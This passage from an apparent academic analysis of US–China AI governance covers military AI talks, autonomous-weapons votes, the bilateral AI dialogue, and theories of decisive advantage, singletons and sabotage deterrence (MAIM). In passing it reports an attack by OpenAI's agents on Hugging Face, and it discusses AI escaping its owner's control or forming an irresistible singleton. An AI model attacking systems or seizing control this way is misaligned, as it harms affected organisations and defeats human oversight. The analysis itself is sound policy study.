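The strictest AI rules now in force come from the European Union, which leads neither camp. Its AI Act lets regulators fine American, Chinese and European companies alike up to 7 per cent of their worldwide turnover for prohibited uses of AI. The Act provides for inspection and punishment on a regional scale, which other governments can copy or avoid, and this supports the more hopeful view of the regime complex. It would not restrain a military laboratory in the United States or China, because it applies to the European market and exempts military uses.

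### Military AI

The United States and China have both moved away from common principles over three summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). In The Hague in February 2023, about 60 governments, including both powers, endorsed a call for responsible use. In Seoul in September 2024, a similar number, including the United States but not China, endorsed a more detailed "blueprint for action". In A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present supported the declaration, and neither the United States nor China did. The Dutch defence minister said that governments faced a prisoner's dilemma, because they wanted responsible limits but did not want to restrict themselves while their adversaries moved ahead.

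His explanation is the standard realist one, and it fits the overall decline but is less able to explain the change in the American position. The United States endorsed the Seoul text when military competition with China was already intense, then elected a president who disliked international rules in general.

The same thing is clearer in the UN votes on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human deciding on each attack. The table gives the results in the General Assembly's disarmament committee.

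| Year | For | Against | Abstaining | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | For | Against |
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | For | Against |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Against | Against |

The American vote changed between November 2024 and November 2025, and the new administration is a more likely cause than rivalry with China, which was just as strong in 2024. Also in 2025, the United States and Russia voted against a resolution about the dangers of using AI in the command of nuclear weapons, although the previous American president had agreed with Xi Jinping a year earlier that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

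China's position is harder to read from its votes. It has said since 2018 that it favours a ban on autonomous weapons, but it abstained in the votes on them in 2023 and 2025. Under its definition, the ban would cover only weapons that hardly any army would want, so China could support it without giving up anything it was likely to build. To be banned, a weapon would have to be, among other things, impossible to switch off once it had started.

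For a decade, the main candidate to host formal negotiations on autonomous weapons has been the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty on arms that cause excessive or indiscriminate harm. A group of experts from its member states has been drafting possible rules, which would ban autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war and restrict the rest. The group's deadline was the treaty's review conference, scheduled for Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026, where decisions require consensus and a single government can therefore block an agreement.

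This makes the conference a poor test of the rivalry between Washington and Beijing. Russia has opposed binding rules throughout, more because of its own army than because of American or Chinese AI. India, which belongs to neither camp, voted against the 2023 resolution because it preferred to keep the matter inside the convention. If the conference decided to negotiate binding rules, with American, Chinese and Russian consent, that would be strong evidence for the liberals. If members only agreed to keep talking, it would be hard to tell which government was to blame. The majority could write a treaty elsewhere, as other countries did to ban landmines in 1997, but the states with the most advanced weapons might never join.

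### The US–China dialogue

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, six months after Presidents Biden and Xi had agreed to them in California. The Americans wanted to discuss the dangers of advanced systems and criticised China's misuse of AI. The Chinese delegation objected to American restrictions on its technology. The two governments published no joint statement and held no second round while Biden was in office.

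The presidents produced a clearer result when they met in Lima in November 2024. Both governments recorded in their accounts of the meeting that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was a rule only in the sense that both had endorsed the same statement, and neither could check whether the other obeyed it. The promise was also easy to make, because no leader has an obvious reason to let a machine start a nuclear war. Even so, each government can now cite a published text if the other appears to be automating its nuclear command.

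The next official talks on AI came in September 2026, as part of trade negotiations. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led them, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report by Taiwan's UDN. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes a Chinese commerce ministry spokesman who called it the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' "economic and trade consultation mechanism". China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), which summarizes the Xinhua report, describes the exchanges as candid and constructive, which is how diplomats usually describe a meeting without a breakthrough.

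A few days later, Trump received Xi in Washington. The White House then published a fact sheet, which *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) summarises. The two governments would hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next meeting by November, and would set up a channel for communicating about serious incidents. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI of every kind, so the dialogue's name does not limit it to systems more capable than people. Chinese coverage continued to call it an AI dialogue.

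Berkowitz points out that neither side had explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what information each would share. This omission matters because AI has no threshold as obvious as the one the United States and the Soviet Union set in 1971, when they agreed to notify each other at once of any accident that might involve the explosion of a nuclear weapon. The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July 2026 might have justified using the channel, but Hugging Face was not a Chinese company, and Washington might have seen no reason to tell Beijing about an embarrassing failure at an American laboratory.

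A communication channel is also useless if one side won't answer. After American aircraft shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A government that thinks it is being spied on or humiliated may find it more useful to stay silent than to discuss the incident.

Finance and trade officials rarely lead talks of this kind. Their lead role makes it easier to bargain across issues, but also ties the dialogue to a trade truce due to end on 10 January 2027, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026). Washington was already accusing Beijing of failing to deliver the rare earths it had promised.

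#### What happened in November

On 10 November, Bessent described the dialogue's aims in a speech to the National Committee on US–China Relations. He said the countries would continue to compete but needed to reduce risks and avoid misunderstandings, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sputnik, the Russian state news agency, quotes him in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) as saying he expected officials to compare how they test advanced models before release. He described the incident channel as one the governments were still setting up, more than six weeks after the White House had announced it.

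Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. This would extend the 2024 promise from nuclear weapons to war in general, but its status is much weaker. VOA notes that no written statement from the talks includes it.

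The Chinese account is vaguer. Xinhua reported Xi as saying that the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Centrum.cz's Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that the Chinese foreign ministry did not mention limits on military systems. The two presidents may have agreed to exactly what Bessent described, and Beijing may have preferred not to publish it. But because only the United States has publicly described such a promise, it has little basis for holding China to it.

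The terms are also unclear. Centrum.cz raises the question of whether a commander would have to confirm every strike or could approve a whole operation and let the machines carry it out. The difference would be large in a war with hundreds of drones. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has said how anyone would monitor compliance. Monitoring would be hard even with a good definition, because the same drone may be able to operate with or without human approval, and a software update could quickly change the setting.

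A human also needs time to make a real decision. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that China's army wants AI to act faster than its adversaries, and that commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. An officer who approves a target every ten seconds follows the wording of Bessent's rule but may do very little to fulfill its purpose.

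UDN reported that both governments had confirmed the next round of the AI dialogue for 27 November. On 24 November, a caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it as due that month. It is unclear whether the round took place, and no agreement from it is known. The understanding on military AI came from the Shenzhen summit, a separate meeting, so it should not count as the dialogue's first result. The presidents had another chance to discuss the subject at the G20 summit in Miami, due on 14 and 15 December.

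In his Caixin commentary, Gilad Abiri suggests that the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. This would go further than comparing tests, which officials can do without changing any law, because a shared duty to test would require each government to impose it on its own companies. The United States is unlikely to do so because Trump opposes international regulation.

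Rivalry explains why the US–China track is so narrow better than the other causes do. No large industry lobbies against a hotline, and talks between two governments don't reduce the sovereignty of either. Both governments have reason to learn what the other is doing and to avoid an accidental war, but neither wants to reveal or give up an advantage. New American limits on China's use of computing power abroad took effect on the day the presidents met in Shenzhen.

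### How far each effort has got

The table shows which of the four levels of governance each effort has reached. No effort that includes both powers has gone beyond the second level, and most have stayed at the first.

| Effort | Level reached | Position of the two powers | Likeliest main cause of the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley summit, 2023 | Regular consultation | Both signed | Shared concern; no cost to either |
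| Paris summit, 2025 | Regular consultation | China signed, the United States refused | American opposition to regulation |
| New Delhi summit, 2026 | Regular consultation | Both signed | Demand for access to AI; a voluntary text |
| UN panel and Global Dialogue | Regular consultation | China in favour, the United States against | American sovereignty doctrine |
| WAICO | None by June 2026 | China leads | Rivalry, and unequal access to AI |
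| Pax Silica | Consultation and general promises, within one camp | The United States leads, China outside | Rivalry |
| REAIM, 2026 | Voluntary rules | Neither signed | Military competition; American change of government |
| Autonomous weapons talks | Regular consultation before the review conference | Both take part | Russian opposition and the need for consensus |
| Nuclear statement, 2024 | Agreed rule without inspection | Both published it | Shared fear of accidental war |
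| AI dialogue and incident channel, 2026 | Regular consultation, partly set up | Both agreed | Rivalry, and shared fear of accidents |
| Shenzhen understanding, 2026 | Possibly an agreed rule | Only an American official has described it | Too little information to say |

The two powers have accepted no rule that would require either to give up much, as realist theory predicted. They have also kept talking despite export controls, tariffs and a quarrel over minerals, as liberal theory predicted. More surprisingly, rivalry was only a secondary cause of many failures. China did not prevent the United States from signing the Paris summit statement or supporting the UN panel. A different American government might have done both while competing just as hard.

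### Room for the middle powers

Other countries can act without waiting for Washington and Beijing to agree. In *Brokerage in the Black Box*, Tran (2026) studies South Korea, Singapore and India as "technological swing states", middle powers with enough technical skill and diplomatic freedom to deal with both sides. They can delay a commitment until they know which technology or set of rules will prevail, join one great power on some issues and stay apart on others, and help governments with different rules to recognise each other's standards.

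Tran argues that the obscurity of AI systems gives these countries an opportunity. Even developers cannot fully explain why a large model produces a particular answer, and great powers have reasons to hide what their models can do, so trust has to come from procedures such as audits and certificates. Medical regulators can approve a drug after careful trials without knowing every detail of how it works, and a country with competent and trusted testers could do something similar for AI.

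India came close to this role in February 2026, when it got both powers to endorse the same declaration and joined Pax Silica in the same week. South Korea hosted the second AI summit and the second REAIM summit, but China declined to endorse the main government text at either. Singapore has had more success with scientists than with governments. In 2025, researchers from American and Chinese institutions met there and agreed on priorities for AI safety research.

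Singapore would find it much harder to certify that a Chinese data centre was keeping to a limit on training. Beijing might trust a Singaporean inspector more than an American one, but the fear of exposure that has defeated other inspection schemes would remain.

Middle powers also depend on American hardware. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that, under the November rule, some foreign data centres that rent large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies must get Washington's permission by 17 February 2027 to keep doing so. A government in Southeast Asia may want to serve both powers, but American officials can decide whether data centres on its territory may rent to Chinese companies.

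Countries other than the great powers have the most freedom where they can act in large numbers. In the General Assembly, they approved the scientific panel over American opposition, and its 40 members can publish evidence about AI without American approval. These countries can also adopt common reporting rules or refuse to buy untested systems. These measures would not stop a great power from training a dangerous model in secret, but they could make open commercial development safer, which would be useful as long as most advanced models are commercial products.

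### Does strategic AI escape these institutions?

Max (2025), in *High vs. Low AGI*, thinks that the regime complex covers only one of two kinds of AGI. It covers "low AGI", the general-purpose systems that companies sell to the public, but not "high AGI", which states build for war and intelligence. Regulators, engineers and companies meet regularly to work on low AGI, so overlapping institutions can make useful rules for it. On his account, high AGI falls outside the regime complex altogether. The two sides have opposed security systems, share no rules, hide their capabilities and cannot check each other's promises.

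He therefore expects "fragmented coexistence", in which governments agree on commercial standards while racing in military AI, perhaps indefinitely. He also doubts that cooperation on ordinary products will make the strategic contest friendlier. Officials who deal with each other daily over technical problems learn to see particular people and difficulties, while war planners see an abstract enemy.

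Much of the record fits this. The UN left military AI out of its panel and dialogue, the EU exempted it from the AI Act, and REAIM lost the support of both great powers. But "altogether" is too strong, because the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons concerned the most strategic decision a government can make. The Cold War is a better counterexample, since the superpowers counted and inspected each other's nuclear missiles, which were as secret and as important as any AI system is today. States with opposed security systems can still agree on rules, and the preconditions Max finds missing were also missing from nuclear arms control until governments created them.

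His evidence that the arrangement could be stable is even weaker. He relies on a 2020 study of EU-Russia relations, which found that trade and energy sales had continued through six years of political crisis. Much of that trade ended after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Russia cut off most of its pipeline gas to Europe, and the EU banned most imports of Russian oil and coal.

The line between Max's two kinds of AI is also hard to maintain. American forces have used Claude, a commercial model, in war, and China's policy of military-civil fusion is meant to cross the line. Max recognises that governments fight over where it lies. When officials classify a chip, a data centre or a model as strategic, they remove it from the area where he expects institutions to work. American controls on computing power have been moving the line for four years, and Chinese and American engineers have less reason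 to meet to discuss the products these controls cover.

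## Whether one power could win and govern the world

The United States and China can keep military AI out of common institutions because neither can force the other to accept a rule. If one of them got far enough ahead in AI, however, it might gain a decisive advantage over every rival and impose its own rules on all of them, in which case the rivalry would have produced a world system of governance.

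### What the winner would control

In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) calls the most complete version of this victory a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any threat to its supremacy, from inside or outside, and controls the main features of its territory, such as taxes and borders.

A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine that nobody could resist. It need not run everything, and could leave most decisions to its members, as a liberal state does. But if the United States could stop every other country from training a dangerous AI system and had no say over Chinese taxes or borders, it would fall short of a singleton. It would still have imposed one rule on the world, enforced by inspections and penalties that applied to every country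 but itself.

Bostrom thinks a singleton is more likely than not in the long run. He points to a trend from bands of hunter-gatherers to chiefdoms, states and international institutions. This trend is weak evidence for a further step to a singleton, since today's international institutions leave governments in charge of their own armies.

He is more persuasive about the stakes. A good singleton could end arms races, which independent states struggle to do. Under a bad one, people would lose the protections of having many states. When one country is badly governed today, its people can emigrate or copy a more successful neighbour, and rivals may overtake it. Nobody could emigrate from a bad singleton, and advanced surveillance might let it last forever.

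### When a lead becomes decisive

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom called a project's advantage decisive if it was enough for complete world domination. According to Katja Grace's chapter summary, *Superintelligence 7* (2014), whether the leading project has such an advantage depends on how much more capable it is than the next one. That gap depends on both how fast AI is improving and how many months separate the two projects. In some of Bostrom's historical examples, the second project was a few months to a few years behind.

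The advantage a lead gives depends on how fast AI capability grows. Suppose, for illustration, that a single number could measure capability and that each project's capability doubles every D months. A project with a lead of L months is then 2^(L/D) times as capable as its rival. With a six-month lead, it is 1.4 times as capable if capability doubles every year, 8 times if it doubles every two months, 64 times if it doubles every month, and about 67 million times if it doubles every week. A lead as short as the one American developers have now would mean little in a slow transition but could be overwhelming in a very fast one.

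Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who contributed a dissenting note to Grace's summary, expects the technology to spread before a small group can use it to rule. He thinks the group would usually do better by selling its invention, and that the rest of the world would do more research than the group could. He estimates that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete everyone else, which he considers conceivable but unlikely.

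His figure applies to a company, but a country with a quarter of the world's output would only need to triple its output to match all the others combined. It would also have to control what its companies built. If American developers sold their systems to customers everywhere, American AI might do much of the world's work without giving the US government power over anyone.

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that even gradual AI progress could give one project a decisive advantage. He imagined a future like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, and gave at least a 30 per cent chance that a single AI project would be able to dominate it. He later wrote that the argument contained a big mistake, so the case for a decisive advantage still depends mostly on a sudden jump in AI progress.

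A government might also decline to use its advantage. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, and it neither conquered the Soviet Union nor forced it to disarm. It had only a handful of bombs in 1946, the Soviet army could have overrun much of Europe in response, and Americans had just fought a world war. According to Grace's summary, Bostrom argues that a superintelligent machine would be more likely than a group of people to use such an advantage to form a singleton. If he is right, a state that won the race could end up under a world order its government did not choose.

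### Why a dominant state might supply rules

A winner could govern a good deal without conquering anyone. Hegemonic stability theory holds that the world economy is most open and orderly when one state, the hegemon, is strong enough to maintain the rules. The classic example is the slump of the 1930s. The economic historian Charles Kindleberger argued in *The World in Depression* (1973) that it was so long and deep because Britain could no longer stabilise the world economy and the United States was unwilling to do so.

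The theory depends on who has a reason to pay for something that benefits everyone. Suppose that a worldwide system for inspecting data centres would cost 10 a year and prevent accidents costing 30, and that each state benefits in proportion to its share of the world economy. A state with half of the world's output would gain 15, so it would pay for the whole system. A state with a tenth would gain only 3, so it would wait for someone else to pay.

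The theory has a weakness. With the same numbers, two states that each had a quarter of the world's output would gain 7.5 apiece, so they could split the cost and both come out ahead. Duncan Snidal made this objection in the 1980s, arguing that a small group of strong states could do a hegemon's work. The United States and China are rich enough to pay for inspection together, without one first defeating the other.

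Robert Gilpin, a realist, gave a harsher account in *War and Change in World Politics* (1981). In his theory, a state tries to change the international system when it expects the benefits to exceed the costs. Great wars have often settled which state dominates, and the winner has then written rules that suit it. Weaker states accept these rules partly out of fear and partly because they get some security and trade. But the winner has to spend more and more to defend its position while its technology spreads to others. Eventually a challenger becomes strong enough to contest the rules.

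Gilpin's theory implies that an AI hegemon would provide only some rules. It would want to stop dangerous projects abroad, because an accident there could harm its own citizens. It would have far less reason to let foreigners inspect its own laboratories, which would by then run the world's most powerful systems. The order it built would also last only as long as its lead over other states, unless AI let it stop its technology from spreading.

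### Outgrowing everyone else

A country might not need to threaten others to win. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay its author calls speculative and tentative, examines whether economic growth alone could give a country a decisive advantage.

To see how quickly growth can change the balance, take a hypothetical country that produces 25 per cent of the world's output. AI lets it grow by 30 per cent a year while everyone else grows by 3 per cent. The ratio of its output to the rest of the world's starts at one to three, and after t years it is

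(1/3) × (1.30/1.03)^t

The country reaches 90 per cent of world output after about 14 years, when it produces nine times as much as the rest of the world combined. By then its economy is about 40 times its original size. The table shows how much longer it takes to reach 90 per cent if growth in other countries also speeds up.

| Annual growth elsewhere | Years until the leader has half of world output | Years until it has 90 per cent |
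|---|---|---|
| 3% | 5 | 14 |
| 20% | 14 | 41 |
| 25% | 28 | 84 |

The head start matters as much as the growth rate. If the rest of the world began growing at 30 per cent nine months after the leader, the leader's share would stop rising at about 28 per cent. The leader would need a head start of nearly five years to reach half. In this example, Chinese AI models' recent lag behind American ones would give the United States almost no advantage if China could put its models to work as quickly.

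Forethought expects something more extreme, in which growth itself keeps accelerating. Once machines can do both mental and physical work, a country can spend its output on more machine labour, which produces more output, which pays for more machines. The essay notes that most economists do not expect AI to speed up growth this much. It models a country's output as

Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is the starting output and k sets the pace. Under this formula, the growth rate is proportional to the size of the economy, so bigger countries grow faster. Suppose that two isolated countries start with outputs of 60 and 40, and that k is 0.001. They initially grow at 6 and 4 per cent a year. The larger one's share of their combined output rises from 60 per cent to 69 per cent after ten years and 93 per cent after 16. Its output would become infinite before the end of the seventeenth year, so the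 formula can describe only a stage of growth before resources run short.

In this model, countries that trade with one another grow as a unit. If the leader had a quarter of world output, the other countries could trade among themselves and, with their combined 75 per cent, outgrow it. A country therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest of the world. Forethought thinks the United States might pass that threshold, because Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution and a similar rise would give the United States about 70 per cent. A share of 25 per cent cannot itself rise eightfold, but multiplying the ratio of American to foreign output by eight, from 1:3 to 8:3, gives 73 per cent. The United States and its allies together already have more than half of world output.

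No country makes everything it needs, and American chip production would suffer badly without ASML's machines. Forethought replies that a break in trade might cut every country's output to a third and still leave the leader with more than half of the world's output. It adds that rapid growth would soon make up the loss, or that the leader could withdraw from trade gradually.

The spread of technology is a more serious obstacle, as Forethought acknowledges. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States. The most profitable use of American AI might be to tell German workers how to build robots in German factories, which would leave the robots in Germany. To prevent this, the US government would have to forbid many sales that would make Americans richer. Forethought doubts that a divided democracy would do this, but thinks a coalition against authoritarian states might,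 as might a small group that had seized power in a coup.

Members of a winning coalition would also have to trust one another. If 100 people had equal shares of the economy and 51 of them could leave the other 49 behind, then 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. Anyone who foresaw this would have a reason not to join. A shared ideology might reassure potential members, and a single country's government could stop part of its own economy from breaking away.

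A leading country might make a temporary advantage permanent by claiming resources in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. Forethought leaves open whether a country with 60 per cent of world output could claim more than 60 per cent of the sun's energy.

Rivals would have years to respond. In the example with 3 per cent growth elsewhere, everyone could see the leader approaching half of the world economy. Other governments could steal its designs, trade with one another, and withhold minerals or machines it still needed. They could also threaten war, which Forethought deliberately sets aside. This omission matters a great deal, because a nuclear-armed rival could be dangerous even if its economy had fallen far behind.

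### Could AI undo nuclear retaliation?

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of military advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" can subdue its enemies in most conflicts but still has to fear their nuclear weapons. It might, for instance, have a cyberweapon that could suddenly wreck another country's power and water systems. A state with a "strategic monopoly" has its rivals at its mercy and need not fear retaliation.

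They suggest several ways that AI could create a strategic monopoly. Better sensors and analysis might make the oceans "transparent", so submarines could no longer hide. AI might locate every mobile missile launcher on land, or design defences that shoot down whatever missiles survive a first attack. It might also create deceptions elaborate enough to make the victim misunderstand what was happening. They add that superintelligence would speed up all military research, so the decisive weapon may be one nobody has thought of yet.

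James Fearon, in RAND's collection, has doubts about a disarming attack, partly because so much would have to go right at once. If a country keeps 200 nuclear weapons in separate places and an attacker can destroy each with 99 per cent probability, the chance of destroying all 200 is 0.99^200, or about 13 per cent, assuming each attempt succeeds or fails independently. Even at 99.9 per cent, there is an 18 per cent chance that at least one weapon survives. Real failures would be linked, since one wrong assumption about submarines could leave all of them intact.

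The defender can also change its forces. Fearon reports a suggestion that countries could keep missile submarines in large lakes, such as Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, if they feared the submarines could be detected at sea. If missile defences improved, states could use weapons that manoeuvre unpredictably, or smuggle small bombs into the other country in advance. Russia has already developed Poseidon, a very long-range nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worried about American missile defences. These responses would preserve deterrence but create new dangers, since bombs hidden in foreign cities are much harder to keep safe than missiles in silos.

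Fearon admits that his argument would fail against some imaginable powers, above all an AI that could control the minds of a country's leaders. He replies that people can't reason about policy if they may assume any ability at all. This is a fair rule for debate, but it doesn't show that such an unforeseen weapon is impossible. The better argument is that a government couldn't be sure the weapon would work before using it, and could lose several cities if it was wrong.

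So AI is more likely to unsettle nuclear deterrence than to abolish it. *By 2040, artificial intelligence could upend nuclear stability* (2018) describes a RAND paper with a similar conclusion, written before today's language models existed. According to the paper, computer-controlled doomsday machines are unlikely, and the greater worry is that AI would encourage people to take apocalyptic risks. Fearon likewise fears a crisis in which each side thinks the other may strike first.

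If other states can still retaliate, economic victory gives the winner less power over them than it seems to. Fearon gives the example of North Korea, which has a tiny economy and about 7 per cent of America's population. The United States still cannot safely invade it and has not been able to make it give up its nuclear weapons. Fearon compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and nuclear crises to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk. A government fighting for its survival may accept more risk than a richer one that only wants it to admit AI inspectors.

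A state with subnuclear dominance could still impose rules on many countries that have neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear-armed ally. It could also win limited wars, as Azerbaijan did in Nagorno-Karabakh with the help of drones. But China, the most important rival in AI and the country the winner would most want to restrain, has nuclear weapons and could refuse. The countries that the winner could dictate to build few advanced AI systems.

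In the past, one group often created a state by gaining military dominance over a territory and subordinating everyone else in it. Before the current AI race, the political scientist Daniel Deudney argued in *On Wells, World Government, and Our Possibly Dystopian Space Future* (2016) that nuclear weapons and the wide spread of other means of violence block this path to a world state. States can destroy one another more easily than before, but conquest is much harder. He thinks the same weapons make it necessary to leave anarchy, and he proposes mutual restraints on violence instead of a central world state. AI would make his claim about conquest false only if it restored the great inequality of force that earlier conquerors had, and Fearon's arguments suggest that this would be hard.

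### Threatening to disable a rival's project

Hendrycks and colleagues oppose any country trying for a strategic monopoly, and they argue that rivals would prevent one. Like Katzke and Futerman, they think a state facing another's dominance has reason to attack first. They add that such a state would also have to fear an AI system escaping its owner's control.

Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting balance Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with mutual assured destruction. Spies would watch for a project that threatened to give its owner dominance. A rival might begin with a covert cyberattack that spoiled a training run, and in an extreme case it might bomb the data centre. Knowing this, neither power would try to gain dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues think this already describes the relationship between the leading AI powers. To keep it stable, they want governments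 to explain in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see some of what happens inside them.

*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025), by the RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, criticises the proposal. Mazarr restates its main objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. The first is that the threat to attack lacks credibility, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. This objection is weaker if the attacker needs only to delay one project, which a cyberattack might do. But the owner could repair the damage and start again, so the attacker would have to keep succeeding.

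A government would also have no clear point at which to attack a rival. Suppose that in any year a rival has a 2 per cent chance of making a real bid for dominance. Intelligence agencies detect 90 per cent of real bids, but raise a false alarm in 10 per cent of other years. Only about 16 per cent of alarms would then be genuine. A government that attacked at every alarm would usually start a conflict when no bid was under way, but if it waited for certainty it might act too late. Mazarr and his colleagues add that a state that reached superintelligence before it was attacked might be able to prevent the attack.

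Mazarr also thinks the analogy with the Cold War is backwards. Each superpower could retaliate after being attacked, so neither gained by striking first. Under MAIM, each side has to stay ready to strike first, which he expects to make both nervous and quick to misread the other.

He proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would also improve its intelligence gathering, keep up in AI, and protect its computers, factories and public services well enough that a sudden attack could not defeat it. The plan depends on his expectation that superintelligence will arrive in many small steps, and sooner in some fields than in others, so that no single moment offers a chance of world domination. He accepts that leaders might behave very differently if they saw one decisive threshold approaching. But people most want a plan for that situation, and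 a promise not to attack would be hardest to keep then.

China might not want to attack even if it expected the United States to succeed. Karl Mueller suggests in RAND's collection that Beijing could prefer to wait for the Americans to do the difficult research, then steal or copy the results and put them to use faster. Sabotage would then deprive China of research it hoped to acquire.

If the threat of sabotage did work, neither power would win, and both would remain rivals. That could make governance harder, because each would have a reason to hide its most important projects from saboteurs, which would also hide them from inspectors. Mazarr's plan has the same problem, since he recommends concealing and dispersing parts of the AI industry.

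But a contest that nobody can win also gives both sides something to negotiate about. A government gives up less by accepting a limit on AI development if its rival would have prevented it from winning anyway. The two powers would need to agree on what counts as a bid for dominance, since otherwise each might attack a project that the other considered ordinary. An agreed definition would itself be a modest common rule. Hendrycks and colleagues propose access to data centres, which could let each side check that the other was following the rule. They also want states to track advanced chips and keep them from terrorists, which both powers could support without limiting themselves.

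The nuclear record makes this more plausible, since the superpowers agreed to limit their missiles only after each could destroy the other. But by then the Cuban missile crisis had already brought them close to war. A balance that relied on sabotage could go through a similar crisis before anyone negotiated, and an attack on a data centre might start it.

### A lead held by democracies

Some people accept that one side may win and want to make sure it is the democratic one. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, from *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner warns that an authoritarian government could use superintelligence to conquer the world and control its own people completely.

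The case for a democracy is strongest if somebody is going to dominate anyway, because a government that courts, newspapers and voters can restrain is less likely to abuse its position than one without those restraints. Democracies also start ahead. The American coalition has more than half of the world economy. In Forethought's model, that is enough to outgrow the rest of the world if the coalition could keep its technology from spreading.

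Dario Amodei's 2024 version added an incentive to join. The coalition would combine military superiority with an offer to share the benefits of AI with a growing group of countries that supported its aims, until its remaining opponents decided they were better off giving up. This resembles the order described by hegemonic stability theory more than conquest, because countries would accept the rules in exchange for benefits they wanted. It might be a good deal for a poor country that needed medicines and computing power.

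China's leaders would have to either join an order whose founders hoped to change China's system of government or try to stop the coalition before it became too strong. In the race models, a rival in that position may take greater risks with safety. Bostrom also warned that trying to create a singleton by force could be costly and dangerous while other powers were still strong.

Any order the coalition managed to impose would lack legitimacy in much of the world, because good government inside the coalition does not give people outside it a reason to regard its commands as right. Suppose Washington and its allies set a limit on AI training for every country. A voter in Ohio who disliked the limit could help vote out the president who set it, but a voter in Jakarta could not, although Indonesia is also a democracy. Someone in Chongqing would have no vote on the limit in either the United States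 or China.

A supporter of the strategy can answer that most people in China have not consented to their present government either, and that rules against a catastrophe are worth having before everyone agrees to them. This is a good argument for a narrow emergency rule, but a much weaker one for permanent power over other countries' economies and armies, especially since AI might make that power impossible to remove.

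The lack of consent would also be a practical problem. If people obey only out of fear, the winner has to keep watching and threatening them, and they have good reason to resist once its lead shrinks. Wendt considers conquest without recognition unstable for a similar reason. A coalition that wanted its rules to outlast its lead would have to give other countries a real part in making them while it was still strong enough to refuse. It might begin by letting the inspectors it demanded in Shenzhen work in California too.

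## Whether shared danger could push rivals into a world state

Even if no country can conquer the rest, rivals might create a world state out of fear. Anarchy pushes them to develop more destructive weapons, and living without a common authority may eventually become more dangerous than accepting one. The rivalry over AI would then undermine the system of separate states that produces it.

### Realists who considered world government

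Two of the best-known realists of the early Cold War, the American theologian Reinhold Niebuhr and Hans Morgenthau, explained world politics by fear and the wish to survive. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing Humanity’s failure to establish Existential Security*, describes how these ideas led them to consider some form of world government as the answer to the nuclear danger. Morgenthau complained in 1961 that people still thought of nuclear death as the old kind of destruction on a larger scale, when it had changed the meaning of human existence.

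Neither Niebuhr nor Morgenthau could see how to create a world state. In a 1949 essay, *The Illusion of World Government*, Niebuhr argued that a government can keep order only among people who already feel they belong together, and that fear of the bomb would not create this feeling between Americans and Russians. Morgenthau thought that lasting peace required a world state, which in turn required a world community that did not exist. He hoped diplomacy could prevent a major war long enough for such a community to grow.

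John Herz, the political scientist who coined the term "security dilemma", argued in 1957 that the territorial state was losing its purpose. People had been loyal to states because borders, fortresses and armies kept enemies out, but bombers and missiles could fly over them. Herz also doubted the common view that fear of retaliation would keep the peace. According to van Munster and Sylvest (2013), in *Beyond Deterrence*, he accepted that deterrence had worked so far but thought it relied on leaders who were sane, who read one another correctly and whose officers were not too quick to fire. By 1968, Herz had withdrawn much of his forecast. The superpowers had avoided war, and the new states of Asia and Africa were as attached to their territory as the old ones.

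### Deudney on weapons and the size of states

Daniel Deudney turned Herz's idea into a general theory, which Wendt summarises. The more destructive weapons become, the larger a state has to be to protect its people. A medieval lord could hold out behind stone walls until kings acquired artillery that could destroy them. Larger kingdoms then provided better protection, but nuclear missiles have left the states that succeeded them unable to protect their people. Deudney compares states before the nuclear age to billiard balls, which survive a collision, and nuclear-age states to eggs, which break. On this reasoning, only a worldwide authority can now provide security.

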